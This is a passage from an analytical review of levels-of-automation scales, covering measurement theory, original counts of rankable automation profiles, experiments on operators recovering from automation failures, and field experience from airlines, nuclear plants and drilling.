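A nominal scale sorts things into kinds. If a hospital numbers its wards from 1 to 10, the numbers identify which patients share a ward, but a higher number doesn't mean more of anything. An ordinal scale also ranks things. Finishing places in a race give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them. On an interval scale, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in what is measured. The step from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as the step from 20 to 30, so a researcher can average temperatures or say that a tank warmed twice as much in one hour as in the next.

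A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. Suppose a school ranks one pupil above another only if her marks are at least as good in both French and mathematics, and better in one of them. If one pupil has the better mark in French and the other has the better mark in mathematics, neither ranks above the other, and they are not equal either.

These differences limit what researchers can do with level numbers. A crew that works half a shift at level 2 and half at level 8 has an average level of 5, but at level 5 the computer waits for approval before it acts, which it never did during the shift. Kendall's tau, the rank correlation in the 2014 meta-analysis, avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the conditions, but it still requires an order. If nobody can rank two systems and one of them does worse after a breakdown, the result neither supports nor contradicts the lumberjack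 effect. A researcher who ranked the systems after seeing the result could choose the order that supported the effect or the one that contradicted it.

Michell (2012), in *Alfred Binet and the Concept of Heterogeneous Orders*, describes attributes whose degrees have a genuine order although the steps between them differ in kind, such as the security of prisons. One prison may be more secure than another because it has a higher wall, and a third more secure still because it has more guards, but walls and guards are not amounts of the same thing. With temperature, by contrast, a difference of one degree is the same kind of difference throughout, even though water changes from ice to liquid to steam as it warms. Michell holds that only attributes of this uniform sort can be measured in the strict sense. He finds the idea of heterogeneous orders already implied in the French mathematician Jules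 Tannery's objection to the measurement of sensations. Michell thinks that Alfred Binet, who built the first intelligence scale, was drawing on Tannery and the philosopher Henri Bergson when he denied that the scale measured intelligence and called intellectual qualities "a hierarchy among diverse intelligences".

Michell believes that psychological attributes in general are, as far as anyone knows, either unordered or ordered in this uneven way. *Causal Rasch models*, a reply from within psychological testing, disputes this and compares a test of reading ability to a thermometer. The dispute is about whatever lies behind a test score, and nobody can observe that. The ten levels of automation are easier to judge because their creators wrote down what changes at each step.

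### What rises through the ten levels

In the short list of 2000, different things change at different points:

| Levels | What changes from one level to the next |
|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | How many options the computer offers: all of them, a few, or one |
| 5 and 6 | Whether the person must approve the action or can only veto it in time |
| 7 to 9 | Whether the person hears about the action always, on request, or when the computer decides |

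None of the three quantities that might plausibly order the levels changes at every step. The computer's share of the work grows up to level 5, as it finds the options, narrows them, picks one and starts the action. It does not grow from level 5 to level 6, where the computer only begins to treat the person's silence as consent, or from level 7 to level 9. The person's say over the decision shrinks up to level 7 but cannot shrink further, because a report that a vehicle has already left gives the operator no say over whether it leaves. The person knows about every action up to level 7, and may first miss some at level 8, where the computer reports only if asked.

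So no single quantity changes at every step. A supporter of the scale can still argue that each level has at least as much computer work as the one before it and gives the person no more say and no more knowledge. If that is right, the ten descriptions have an order of Michell's uneven kind, and it makes sense to say that level 7 is higher than level 4, but not that level 8 is twice level 4.

The order holds for the ten descriptions but not for every system a designer might build, because the three quantities can vary separately. Suppose one undersea vehicle gives its operator ten minutes' notice to veto each run, and afterwards reports what it did only if the operator asks. Its notice puts it at level 6 and its reporting at level 8. A second vehicle gives no notice but always reports afterwards, which puts it at level 7. The scale has no rule for deciding whether the first vehicle, whose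 operator has more say, is more or less automated than the second, whose operator is better informed.

Johnson and colleagues drew much the same hybrid in their critique of levels, adding level 8's reporting on request to level 6. They thought this hardly departed from Sheridan and Verplank's intentions, since the pair had mentioned other possible variations in a footnote to their 1978 table. The condensed list has no such footnote, so readers who know only that list could easily assume its ten rows are the only possible arrangements.

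Even the early levels are less orderly than they seem. Offering a few options (level 3) ranks below suggesting one (level 4), but Johnson and colleagues pointed out that a machine that filters the options has a lot of control over the decision if the person has no other way to learn what they are. An operator who sees only three of the five sonar objects can't choose the other two, while an operator who gets a single suggestion but also has the full sonar record can choose any of the five. The second operator has more say, despite working at the higher level. The order of levels 3 and 4 therefore depends on what else is on the screen, which the list leaves out.

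Johnson and colleagues also asked whether starting an action should count for more than reporting it, and thought the answer probably depended on how critical the action and the information were. They noted that a level 6 machine looks fully autonomous if autonomy means being able to do the whole task, but not autonomous at all if it means being self-directed.

Miller (2017) used an e-mail filter to illustrate his objection that discrete levels lose detail. The filter might delete obvious junk without telling anyone, move doubtful messages to a folder the user can check, and put a warning on others. Assigning one level to the whole filter would hide these differences, and Miller argued that assigning a level to each stage of each component would still hide some of them.

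The original authors claimed less for their table than later users did. Its title, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected. A researcher can keep the ten numbers as names for ten common arrangements, and describe options, consent and reporting separately when a system matches none of them. Another remedy is to grade only one thing. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) does this with five levels defined by the user's role, from operator to observer.

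### Counting the rankable pairs

The four-stage model avoids some of this trouble by giving each stage its own level, but the difficulty returns in ranking whole automation profiles. The count below shows how often it arises, and is original arithmetic, not a published result.

If each of four stages can be manual (0), low (1) or high (2), there are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible profiles and 81 × 80 / 2 = 3,240 pairs of different profiles. Under the school's rule for French and mathematics, extended to four stages, one profile outranks another only if it is at least as high at every stage and higher at one or more.

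At a single stage, two profiles A and B can have nine combinations of levels. In six of them B is at least as high as A: (0,0), (0,1), (0,2), (1,1), (1,2) and (2,2), with A's level first. Over four stages that makes

6⁴ = 1,296

cases in which B is at least as high as A throughout. In 81 of them the two profiles are identical, and taking those away leaves 1,215. Each rankable pair appears among these exactly once, with the lower profile as A. The share of pairs that anyone can rank by this rule is therefore

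1,215 / 3,240 = 37.5%.

With ten levels at each stage, B is at least as high as A in 55 of 100 combinations. The same steps give 55⁴ − 10⁴ = 9,140,625 rankable pairs out of 49,995,000, or about 18%. Finer grading leaves a smaller share of pairs rankable because ties are rarer, so two profiles are more likely to differ in opposite directions. As the number of levels grows, the share would approach 12.5%.

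These percentages are shares of the possible profiles, not of the machines people buy. Engineers rarely build a pump that acts on its own decisions but has no automation of action, so many of the 81 profiles are unlikely or impossible. The share among real products could be much higher or lower than 37.5%.

Endsley and Kaber's ten levels of 1999 do much better under the same rule. Each of their four functions belongs to the human, to both or to the computer, which can be scored 0, 1 or 2. Of the 45 pairs of levels, 42 follow the rule. The exceptions are level 3 against level 4, and level 7 against both 6 and 8. At level 7, the "rigid system", the computer alone generates the options and the human alone selects one. At level 6 they share both jobs, so generating is less automated than at level 7 and selecting is more automated. The ten combinations Endsley and Kaber chose climb fairly steadily,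 but their numbering does not give a complete order.

### What the postulate about later stages adds

The rule used in the count treats the four stages alike. The 2014 meta-analysis also had a postulate that a later stage counts as more automation, which makes more pairs rankable. How many depends on how far one takes it. (The numbers here are original arithmetic too.)

If the postulate applies only to systems with one automated stage, it ranks (0, 1, 0, 0) below (0, 0, 1, 0). Combined with the stage-by-stage rule, it adds 154 pairs and raises the share that can be ranked to about 42%. A stronger version would count a profile as more automated whenever two of its levels are swapped so that the higher one comes later. That version adds 1,011 pairs to the original 1,215 and raises the share to about 69%. The remaining 1,014 pairs, including the confounded case from the meta-analysis, still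 can't be ranked.

The bolder version would also rank the two hospital systems from the four-stage model. System A has the profile (2, 2, 0, 1), and system B, if "fairly high" counts as high, has (1, 0, 2, 2). Swapping A's levels for analysis and selection, then its levels for acquisition and implementation, gives B's profile. Each swap moves the higher level to a later stage, so B would count as more automated. But a doctor might reasonably think that a machine which hides normal readings and makes the diagnosis has taken over more of the job than one which picks a drug from the doctor's own diagnosis. That view is consistent with the stage-by-stage rule, because the extra rankings come entirely from a decision to count later stages for more.

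### Why the experiments could manage without a full order

A partial order was enough for the meta-analysis, because none of its 18 experiments compared two systems that the postulates could not rank.

This is partly a result of how experiments are designed. An experimenter usually starts with one aid and adds to it. In the life-support experiment, for example, each aid did everything the one below it did and something more. Conditions built this way always form a ranked series, which can have up to nine members when there are three levels at each of four stages. The existence of unrankable profiles is therefore not a good reason to doubt the meta-analysis, though critics have other reasons.

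A hospital buying equipment, by contrast, may have to choose between a monitor that diagnoses and a pump that selects the dose, made by different companies, where each does something the other doesn't. The lumberjack effect doesn't predict which will leave the staff in more trouble after a breakdown. The hospital could still use the procedure that Parasuraman and colleagues offered as an "objective basis" for design, since it treats each stage separately and doesn't require a total. But the hospital can't add up the stages to estimate the expected harm. Jamieson and Skraaning questioned whether levels are useful to designers at all. The count supports their doubt only for choices of this kind, not for a choice between two versions of the same product where one simply adds functions.

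The count also bears on Wickens's proposal to simplify or elaborate the model. Merging the four stages into two leaves nine profiles and 36 pairs, of which 27 (75%) can be ranked. If the model instead keeps four stages and adds transparency, with three grades, as a factor in the harm after a failure, a designer can be sure that one system carries more risk than another only if the first is at least as automated at every stage and no more transparent. Only about 26% of pairs meet that condition. A more elaborate model may be more accurate where it makes a prediction, but it will predict the outcome of fewer choices unless somebody works out how the factors trade off.

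### How researchers could find the trade-offs

The 2014 team called for experiments that might lead to a proper scale. Judges, such as nurses or pilots, could compare pairs of profiles and say which has more automation. Comparing all 3,240 pairs at 20 seconds each would take a judge 18 hours. A smaller study could vary only diagnosis and treatment choice, with three levels of each. That gives nine profiles and 36 pairs, which would take 12 minutes at the same pace. The stage-by-stage rule already ranks 27 of those pairs, so the new information would come from the judges' answers on the other nine.

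Researchers could then check whether any set of weights fits the answers. Suppose the judges rate software that only lists possible causes as at least as automated as software that only lists possible treatments. They also rate software that names one cause and lists treatments as at least as automated as software that lists causes and picks one treatment. If weights are added up, the first answer implies that the first step up in diagnosis adds at least as much automation as the first step up in treatment, and the second answer implies the same for the second step. Naming one cause with no help on treatment must therefore be at least as much automation as picking one treatment with no help on diagnosis. If the judges consistently say the opposite, no weights can represent their view, and averaging or summing the levels is a mistake.

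This is a simple form of additive conjoint measurement, a technique for testing whether rankings of combinations can support numerical values for their parts. *All metrics are equal, but some metrics are more equal than others*, a review of how researchers use the word "metric", mentions the technique as a way of making measurements quantitative. Nine profiles would show, at best, which steps are larger than others but not their exact values, so the result would fall between an ordinal and an interval scale. More levels or stages would narrow the range of possible weights.

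Judges can only show what people mean by "more automation", and they may disagree. Designers care more about performance, so a second kind of study would build the nine systems and measure how people work with them and how they recover when the systems break down. With 14 people for each system, as in the life-support experiment, it would need 126 participants. The order might also depend on the outcome measured. Diagnostic software might save doctors more work than software that picks the drug, but leave them better able to cope when it stops working. The order for workload would then differ from the order for recovery, and no single degree of automation could predict both.

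## What the experiments on degree of automation varied

To compare two degrees of automation, researchers have to build two systems, and the more automated one usually differs in several ways. It may show people different information, leave them less to practise, or give them less time to respond. If people using it recover badly from a failure, any of these differences could be the reason. Designers need to know which, because regular drills might make up for lost practice, and a better display for missing information, without any reduction in automation.

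### Lost practice in the life-support experiment

Manzey and colleagues described their life-support experiment in enough detail to show how many things can change together. Each of the three aids had a group of 14 students, who used it for three blocks of 40 minutes. In each block, the aid correctly diagnosed six faults. The groups differed as follows:

| | Diagnosis aid | Advice aid | Action aid |
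|---|---|---|---|
| What the aid displays | The name of the fault | The fault and a list of actions | The fault and a list of actions |
| Who carries out the actions | The student | The student | The aid, once the student confirms |
| Correctly diagnosed faults during which the student steadied the system by hand | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| Mean time with oxygen out of range | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |

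When everyone worked by hand again in the last block, the students who had used the diagnosis and advice aids kept the oxygen in range considerably better than in the first block. Those who had used the action aid did slightly worse than in the first block.

The simplest explanation is practice. The first two groups had steadied the system during 18 more faults, and the action group had not. Most of the gap arose because the other groups improved, so the result is better evidence that the action group missed a chance to learn than that it lost a skill.

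Practice would also explain why the students' diagnoses didn't suffer. The instructions warned them to check the aid before ordering a repair, and on average they opened more than 90% of the readings they needed to do so. They therefore kept practising diagnosis even though the aid was doing it for them.

A supporter of the lumberjack effect could answer that more automation causes people to lose practice, which is true unless someone arranges drills. But the usual explanation of the effect is that people stop attending to the situation, and the two explanations lead to different advice. If lost practice is the problem, a designer can keep the action aid and have operators steady the system by hand for every third fault, but these drills may not help much if the problem is attention. Manzey and colleagues had no group that both used the action aid and practised, so their results don't distinguish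 between the two explanations.

The action aid, which automated the last stage, also changed how students handled the earlier stage of diagnosis, although all three aids diagnosed faults in the same way. Students with the action aid ordered the right repair sooner, but they did less checking when it was laborious. To tell some faults apart, a student had to try a control action and watch the result, and the action group tended to skip this.

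Even so, the action group was no more likely than the others to accept the one wrong diagnosis. Of the 18 students who accepted it across the three groups, 11 had opened all the readings needed to recognize the error. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual, while those who missed it spent no longer than when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suggested that some students had looked at the readings without taking them in.

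Experience with an aid may matter more than its degree of automation. Manzey and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments with a similar aid, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The rates varied much less across the three aids in Manzey and colleagues' own study, from 36% to 50%. People who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to rely on it without proper checks.

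In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues kept the degree of automation constant and varied the students' experience with the aid. All 88 students used the action aid, which correctly diagnosed either five or 20 faults before the critical failure. Half of the students also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. Failures affected the students more than correct operation did. A comparison of degrees that tests only the first failure may therefore not apply to operators who have already seen the automation fail.

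### A contrary result with a veto

Lorenz and three colleagues (2002) had used essentially the same life-support task and obtained a contrary result. According to Manzey and colleagues, they compared an aid that gave a diagnosis and recommended actions with one that also carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After the aid broke down completely, people who had used the more automated version did better. They had also spent more time checking its diagnoses.

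The aid that acted in Manzey's experiment waited for the student to confirm, so a student who confirmed quickly finished sooner. The one in Lorenz's experiment always waited for a fixed interval, so the operator gained nothing by hurrying and could use the time to check. On the short list of ten levels, Manzey's aid is at level 5 and Lorenz's is at level 6. The more automated aid may have encouraged more care, at least when the interval was long enough for checking.

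Manzey and colleagues thought that the difference in time pressure, together with strong effects of practice, made Lorenz's result hard to interpret. Their account of that result is not entirely consistent, since they later describe its effects on return-to-manual performance as comparable to their own. A simple experiment could test the role of time by using an aid like Manzey's that did not accept a confirmation for the first 20 seconds. If its users then checked as carefully as Lorenz's did, the pace would explain more than the degree of automation.

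### Which function the machine takes over

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people who used an expert system for a navigation task. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and these delays were associated with low situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought awareness was low most likely because people had shifted from working out answers to receiving them. Manzey and colleagues add that the greatest loss occurred with a "consensual" expert system, which resembled Manzey and colleagues' own action aid.

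A person who is given an answer also gets less practice at working one out, and may see different feedback from the task. Endsley and Kiris listed lost skill and changed feedback among the possible causes of poor takeovers from automation. Both could occur alongside low awareness, so the link between low awareness and slow decisions doesn't prove that one caused the other.

In the test of Endsley and Kaber's ten levels, thirty people worked on a simulated control task in which the automation failed several times. The results in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* depended on the function that the computer took over:

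- Automating implementation helped performance most while everything worked, but people recovered less well from failures if they had no part in implementation. This is the lumberjack pattern.
- Performance was worse when the human and the computer generated options together than when either did it alone.
- Automating selection went with lower workload and higher situation awareness, but improved performance only slightly.

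The second result does not fit a steady rise with the degree of automation, because joint generation lies between human and computer generation. The third result contradicts the prediction that awareness falls as automation increases. A single correlation between level of automation and performance would average these effects and could hide all of them.

The numbering of the levels also makes some comparisons hard to interpret. Five of the nine steps between adjacent levels reassign one function, and the other four reassign two. From level 4 to level 5, only implementation changes, going from shared between human and computer to done by the computer alone. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts to share in generating options, but the human also regains a share of implementation. If people do worse at level 4 than at level 3, either change could be responsible.

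Stage and displayed information can change together in the same way. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested four aids for military command decisions. One only supplied information, and the other three supported the decision at different levels. All four helped when they were accurate, but the one that recommended a specific option did the most damage when it was wrong.

That result could mean that people think less when a machine chooses for them, but it could also depend on what the machine displays. Someone who sees only "use unit 3" has less to check than someone who sees each unit's distance and fuel. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to test a version that recommends an option and also shows the information behind it. If people caught as many errors with this version as with the information aid, the harm would have come from the missing information, and later-stage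 automation would be safer than it looked.

### A wrong diagnosis and a wrong movement

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the trade-off with a simulated robot arm in space. Their 36 participants acted as payload specialists and moved the arm to a target with two kinds of automation, one that recommended camera views and one that controlled the arm's path. Performance improved and workload fell as the automation moved to later stages, but failures then had severe consequences. Li and colleagues recommended a medium stage of automation.

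The experiment included failures of the path control and of a separate hazard-avoidance system. Sebok, Wickens and Gacy (2011), in *Automation for Human-Robotic Interaction*, graded the automation of a robotic arm. At the low level for carrying out movements, the operator controls the angle of each joint. At the intermediate level, the operator steers the arm through space and the machine works out the angles. At the high level, the operator only designates a point and the machine moves the arm there.

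An operator who moves every joint by hand has no automatic path that could go wrong, so the manual condition has no exact counterpart to this failure. The hazard warning can fail whether the operator or the machine is steering. But the researchers did not vary the warning's stage, and poor performance when it fails might come from trusting the warning too much.

Sebok and colleagues also listed several ways in which such automation can go wrong. It can miss a hazard, raise a false alarm, recommend a course that is riskier than the current one, or carry out the wrong movement. Suppose the arm is passing close to a table. A false alarm delays the operator by a few seconds, and a bad recommendation has no effect until the operator follows it. A wrong movement, however, may drive the arm into the table before the operator understands what is happening. If wrong movements cause the most collisions,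 the reason may be that operators had the least time to respond, rather than the worst situation awareness.

Researchers can make failures more alike by giving people equal time to respond, making the errors equally visible, and setting the same penalty for missing them. They cannot make the failures identical, because an operator can reject a wrong diagnosis before anything happens but has to notice and undo a wrong movement, which has already changed the situation.

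Manzey and colleagues avoided part of this difficulty by having all three aids give the same wrong diagnosis. This allowed a fair comparison of how readily students believed a diagnosis, but the experiment did not test what happens when an action aid diagnoses a fault correctly and then carries out the wrong repair. The breakdown in the last block was also mild. The aids were absent from the start of the block, which followed a short break, so no student had to notice in the middle of a fault that the aid had stopped.

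The kind of error may matter at a single degree of automation too. In Wickens, Clegg and colleagues' *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, the first failure after a run of correct operation was either incorrect advice or missing advice. *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support* (Rovira and Parasuraman, 2007) compared air traffic controllers' performance with automation prone to misses and automation prone to false alarms. Performance was somewhat worse with the misses, but this was only a marginal trend. An experimenter who pairs misses with one aid and false alarms with another could mistake such a difference for an effect of degree.

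### A design that would separate the factors

An experiment could separate these influences by combining every setting of each factor with every setting of the others, which is called a factorial design. For the life-support task, it might use four factors:

| Factor | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | The aid helps with the diagnosis | The aid helps to choose the repair |
| Level | It lists several possible answers | It gives one answer |
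| Information | It shows only the answer | It also shows the readings behind the answer |
| Failure | It stops working | It gives a wrong answer |

These settings make 16 versions. All the students would steady the system by hand for the same number of faults, so every group would get the same amount of practice. In the critical failure, everyone would face the same fault and have the same time before the oxygen ran low. When the aid gave a wrong answer, the same readings would contradict it in every version.

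With 14 students for each version, as in Manzey's groups, the experiment would need 224. That is a lot of students, but it would use them well, because each comparison of two settings would have 112 on each side. By the usual approximation, two groups of size n have an 80% chance of revealing a difference of

2.8 × √(2/n)

standard deviations, at the 5% significance level in a two-tailed test. For two groups of 14 this is about 1.06, so all but very large effects could easily escape notice. For two groups of 112 it is about 0.37.

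The more interesting results would concern combinations of factors, for example whether a wrong answer does more harm when it is a repair than when it is a diagnosis. Such an effect would have to be about 0.75 standard deviations to have the same chance of detection, because the estimate compares two differences, each between two groups of 56. An experiment of this size could therefore miss a moderate combined effect.

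This design leaves out the stage where automation carries out actions, because that stage has no equivalent of "lists several possible answers". A second experiment could cover it by comparing an aid that waits for approval with one that acts unless the operator vetoes it, each with and without manual drills. This would test the practice explanation directly and show whether Lorenz's result depended on the fixed interval.

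Researchers have sometimes combined levels of automation with different faults, though less completely. Idaho National Laboratory compared manual, intermediate, adaptable and automatic versions of a simplified process-control task under varying faults. Its design was nested, meaning that some conditions occurred only within others, so it cannot separate every combination. The adaptable version is also hard to place in the series, because "adaptable" usually means that the operator can change the level during the task. It therefore differs from the other versions in giving the operator a choice, as well as in how much is automated.

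A computer model could help researchers choose which combinations to try on people. Sebok and colleagues were building a tool that lets a user set the automated systems, their reliability and the type of failure separately. A simulated operator then works with a NASA training simulation of a robot arm. Running another combination takes a few key presses and no new participants. However, the results depend on what the programmers assumed about where operators look and how they decide, so the team planned to check the model against real operators' performance first.

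### The shortage of professional operators

Only four of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis did not use students. Jamieson and Skraaning put these four in a separate table, and its main values are below. A dash marks a value missing from their table.

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military personnel, on a task outside their expertise | −.816 | – | 0 |
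| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Active-duty military personnel, on a futuristic task | 0 | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |

The full table, which also covers workload and secondary tasks, has 12 correlations across the four experiments, and ten of them are zero. The other two have opposite signs, because more automation made routine work worse in one experiment and better in another. Jamieson and Skraaning saw these results as a stark contrast to the meta-analysis's conclusions.

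Their table is reason to doubt the lumberjack effect among professionals, but it doesn't show that the effect is absent. Six of the ten zeros come from Metzger and Parasuraman, whose experiment is the only one of the four with a value for performance after a breakdown. A zero may also mean only that an experiment was too small to find a difference.

The table also omits how wrong advice harmed professional pilots' performance in Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment. The pilots sometimes followed a wrong aid even though the movements they felt contradicted it. The more automated aid did more harm, so the results fit the lumberjack effect much better than the single value of +1 for routine performance suggests.

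Other experiments with professionals show some of the same benefits and harms. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), twelve professional pilots tracked, monitored and dealt with targets in a flight simulation. They made more tracking errors when they handled the targets by hand than when a computer did part or all of that job. Rovira and Parasuraman's controllers detected conflicts between aircraft better and sooner with reliable automation than without it, but their performance fell significantly when the automation was imperfect. That experiment compared reliable with unreliable automation, so it cannot show whether more automation makes a failure worse.

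### Nuclear operators and the 2020 reply

Jamieson and Skraaning's own evidence comes from realistic simulators of nuclear plants. Their presentation *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* describes two experiments on software that helps operators carry out written procedures. In the first, more automation made routine work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < .014) but had no effect on failure performance, situation awareness or workload. The experiment was small, since its degrees of freedom would fit six people who each worked in all three conditions, or 13 people in three separate groups. Jamieson and Skraaning also noted that participants worked alone instead of in crews and did not have to use the software. They noted that most participants were engineers, although a summary table in the same presentation lists the participants as licensed operators.

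In the second experiment, licensed operators worked in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant, with no procedure automation or one of three degrees of it. The degree had no detectable effect on task performance or workload, but situation awareness improved as automation increased (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05). Jamieson and Skraaning described this improvement as large, with a partial eta-squared (the share of variation associated with a factor after setting aside the other factors) of .30 in an analysis of the linear trend. The overall F value corresponds to a partial eta-squared of only about .11. Despite the improvement in situation awareness, the operators reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation.

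Wickens and colleagues replied in 2020 with five objections to this experiment as a test of the lumberjack effect:

1. The failure was a valve that did not close. The procedure software kept working, so the experiment did not test what happens when the automation itself fails.
2. The measure of situation awareness asked operators which plant readings were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.
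3. Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' ratings, which supported the effect.
4. With eight crews in each counterbalanced condition, the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference in failure performance.
5. It had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare routine work with failures.

The first objection is the most serious. Software that keeps working might well help a crew deal with a broken valve, and that would be consistent with the lumberjack effect. The fifth objection also points to an inconsistency. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table classifies the task performance result as routine work, but their later article on what seems to be the same experiment treats it as performance during a failure.

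Jamieson and Skraaning could respond to the second objection by pointing out that their measure had responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment at the same laboratory. These results are evidence that the measure captures something real, but they don't show that it captures whether operators know the current state of the plant. Wickens and colleagues did not claim that the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms, and they encouraged more research of this kind.

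Jamieson and Skraaning also looked for operators who had lost touch with the plant in a 2009 simulator study. Automation took the reactor from a cold start to 50% power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers used measures of awareness and performance, recordings, interviews and a process expert's judgement to identify 17 probable cases, against 127 in which the operators seemed to be in the loop. After experts had examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected losses of performance were absent. The study gives reason not to assume that highly automated plants leave operators helpless. But it did not compare a high level of automation with a lower one, so it cannot show how performance changes with the degree of automation.

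### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement about the valve is partly a disagreement about words. Skraaning and Jamieson later proposed a taxonomy of automation failures, which Endsley criticised, and they answered fifteen commentaries on it in a rejoinder. The definition decides which experiments can count for or against the lumberjack effect. At least four different events might qualify in a control room:

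| Event | How it bears on the lumberjack effect |
|---|---|
| The procedure software stops | It tests return-to-manual performance |
| The software keeps running and recommends a wrong step | It tests reliance on wrong advice, which the 2014 meta-analysis counted under situation awareness |
| The software works as its designers intended, but in a situation they did not foresee | Experimenters would have to agree whether this is a failure |
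| A valve sticks while the software works correctly | On Wickens and colleagues' view, it does not properly test the effect |

A narrow definition, limited to the first two events, makes the prediction easier to test. Experimenters know when the failure began and which part of the system failed, and they can compare the same failure in several designs. But the prediction covers fewer of the situations that worry people who run plants and ships.

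The grounding of the Royal Majesty shows that an automation failure can be defined in more than one way. When the ship's receiver lost the satellite signal, it began to estimate the position, as its designers had intended. The failure could be the lost signal, the drifting estimate, or the officers' belief that they were still looking at a satellite position. If only the lost signal counts, the automation did not fail after that first moment, although the crew kept relying on it until the ship ran aground.

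A broad definition of automation failure would include such cases, but it can make the lumberjack effect impossible to refute. If any bad outcome involving a machine counts as a failure, a supporter can find confirmation in almost any accident and dismiss a contrary experiment for using the wrong kind of failure. Experimenters could prevent this by stating, before they collect data, which part will fail, how it will fail and what the crew could do about it.

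## Assigning a level to functions in working systems

An experimenter who builds three versions of an aid knows what each one automates, but an airline or a regulator has to work out a level from a finished machine with dozens of functions, some of which people switch on and off during use. This is worth doing only if different people reach the same answer and can use it.

### Aircraft, feature or subfunction

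J3016, the driving automation standard published by SAE, assigns levels to features, although people often speak of a "level 2 car". Streetsblog USA's *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) gives the example of a car with a level 4 feature that works only on highways. The driver may sleep there, but has to wake up and drive on local streets. A car's highest level is therefore a poor guide to what its driver must do at a given moment. ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that J3016 advises against terms that describe the vehicle, rather than the driving, as automated.

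Even knowing the level of each feature may not be enough to assign a level to the whole system, because a combination of features can have a higher level than any of them alone. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, and lane-keeping assistance, which keeps the car in the middle of its lane. Each is at level 1, but a car with both switched on is operating at level 2.

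A feature can also be too large a unit to rate, as with Miller's e-mail filter. The ratings below are illustrative and use the short list of ten levels from 2000.

| What the filter does with a message | Level |
|---|---|
| Leaves it in the inbox with a warning | 4, if the warning counts as a suggestion to delete it |
| Moves it to a junk folder | 8, because the user finds out only by looking |
| Deletes it and keeps no record | 10, because the user has no say and never finds out |

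Someone who knew only that the filter was "level 8" could not tell whether an invoice might be lost permanently. An accurate description would need a level for each kind of message at each stage.

Miller objected more broadly to dividing a continuous range of relationships between people and machines into blocks and treating everything in a block as the same. He accepted that this can be very productive when it removes confusing detail and leaves the relationships that explain what happens. But he thought researchers know too little about how people work with automation to tell which details they can safely drop. They would therefore need the better models Kaber wanted before they could draw up a good set of levels, and could not expect the levels to produce those models.

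This order seems too strict. Biologists sorted animals and plants into families long before they had a theory of evolution, and the sorting helped them find one. Miller's argument is stronger for decisions that depend on the missing details, such as a company's choice of e-mail filter.

### What airlines and drilling engineers found

Some of the best evidence from practice comes from airlines that tried levels as a policy for their pilots. In a 2013 report for the American Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Jamieson and Skraaning quote, a working group on flight deck automation wrote that several airlines had first defined levels explicitly in a simple hierarchy and applied them rigidly. After using the definitions in training and in flight, several concluded that the definitions assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist".

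Assigning a level was difficult because pilots choose the parts of the automatic flight system independently. The autopilot moves the flight controls. The flight director shows the pilot which way to steer, whether or not the autopilot is steering. The autothrottle sets the engine power. Each of these three can be on or off, which gives eight combinations, not counting the flight management system, which handles the route.

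Suppose an airline defined level 1 as flying by hand, level 2 as adding the flight director, level 3 as adding the autothrottle too, and level 4 as adding the autopilot. These levels cover only four of the eight possible combinations of these three systems. They omit, for example, using the autopilot while setting the power by hand. An instruction to "go down a level" could also make a pilot switch off the wrong system, because the one causing trouble might not be the one that moving down a level turns off.

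The airlines revised their policies and let pilots use whatever combination suited the situation, without rigidly defining it as a level. This is good evidence against a single scale for a whole cockpit, because the airlines had tried one in daily operations and had a reason to want it to work. It is weaker evidence against levels in general, because the quoted passage omits how many airlines were involved and whether pilots flew better afterwards. The airlines were also using levels to instruct pilots, which is harder than describing equipment. Kaber's team avoided the problem on the MD-11 by classifying each automatic flight mode separately, but the levels of individual modes still don't give the level of a flight.

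Jamieson and Skraaning had seen similar difficulties in process industries such as power generation, where protective devices, controllers, scripts and larger programs all act on the same plant. They called it speculative to assign such a configuration to one level in a hierarchy.

Their other example comes from oil and gas drilling. At a workshop of the Society of Petroleum Engineers in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oilfield company Schlumberger, reviewed the 1978 scale and Endsley and Kaber's ten levels. The society's technical section on drilling automation had been considering such schemes for five or six meetings. Chapman asked whether anyone there found the concept useful, and nobody said yes. When Jamieson, who was in the audience, checked that he had understood, Chapman replied that levels were an abstraction not "fit for purpose" for designing drilling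 automation.

The engineers' silence is weak evidence, especially as the account comes from a critic of levels. But they had spent several meetings on the idea and had no stake in the academic dispute. They also didn't give up on grading. In *Taxonomy Describing Levels of Autonomous Drilling Systems*, de Wardt, Cayeux and colleagues agree that current classifications often miss the complexity of drilling, and propose a new one that puts numbers on ten traits, including planning, decision making, learning from experience, and the complexity of the surroundings. So at least some drilling specialists wanted a better scale, though adding up the ten numbers would require someone to decide how much weight to give planning relative to learning.

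### How SAE assigns a driving level

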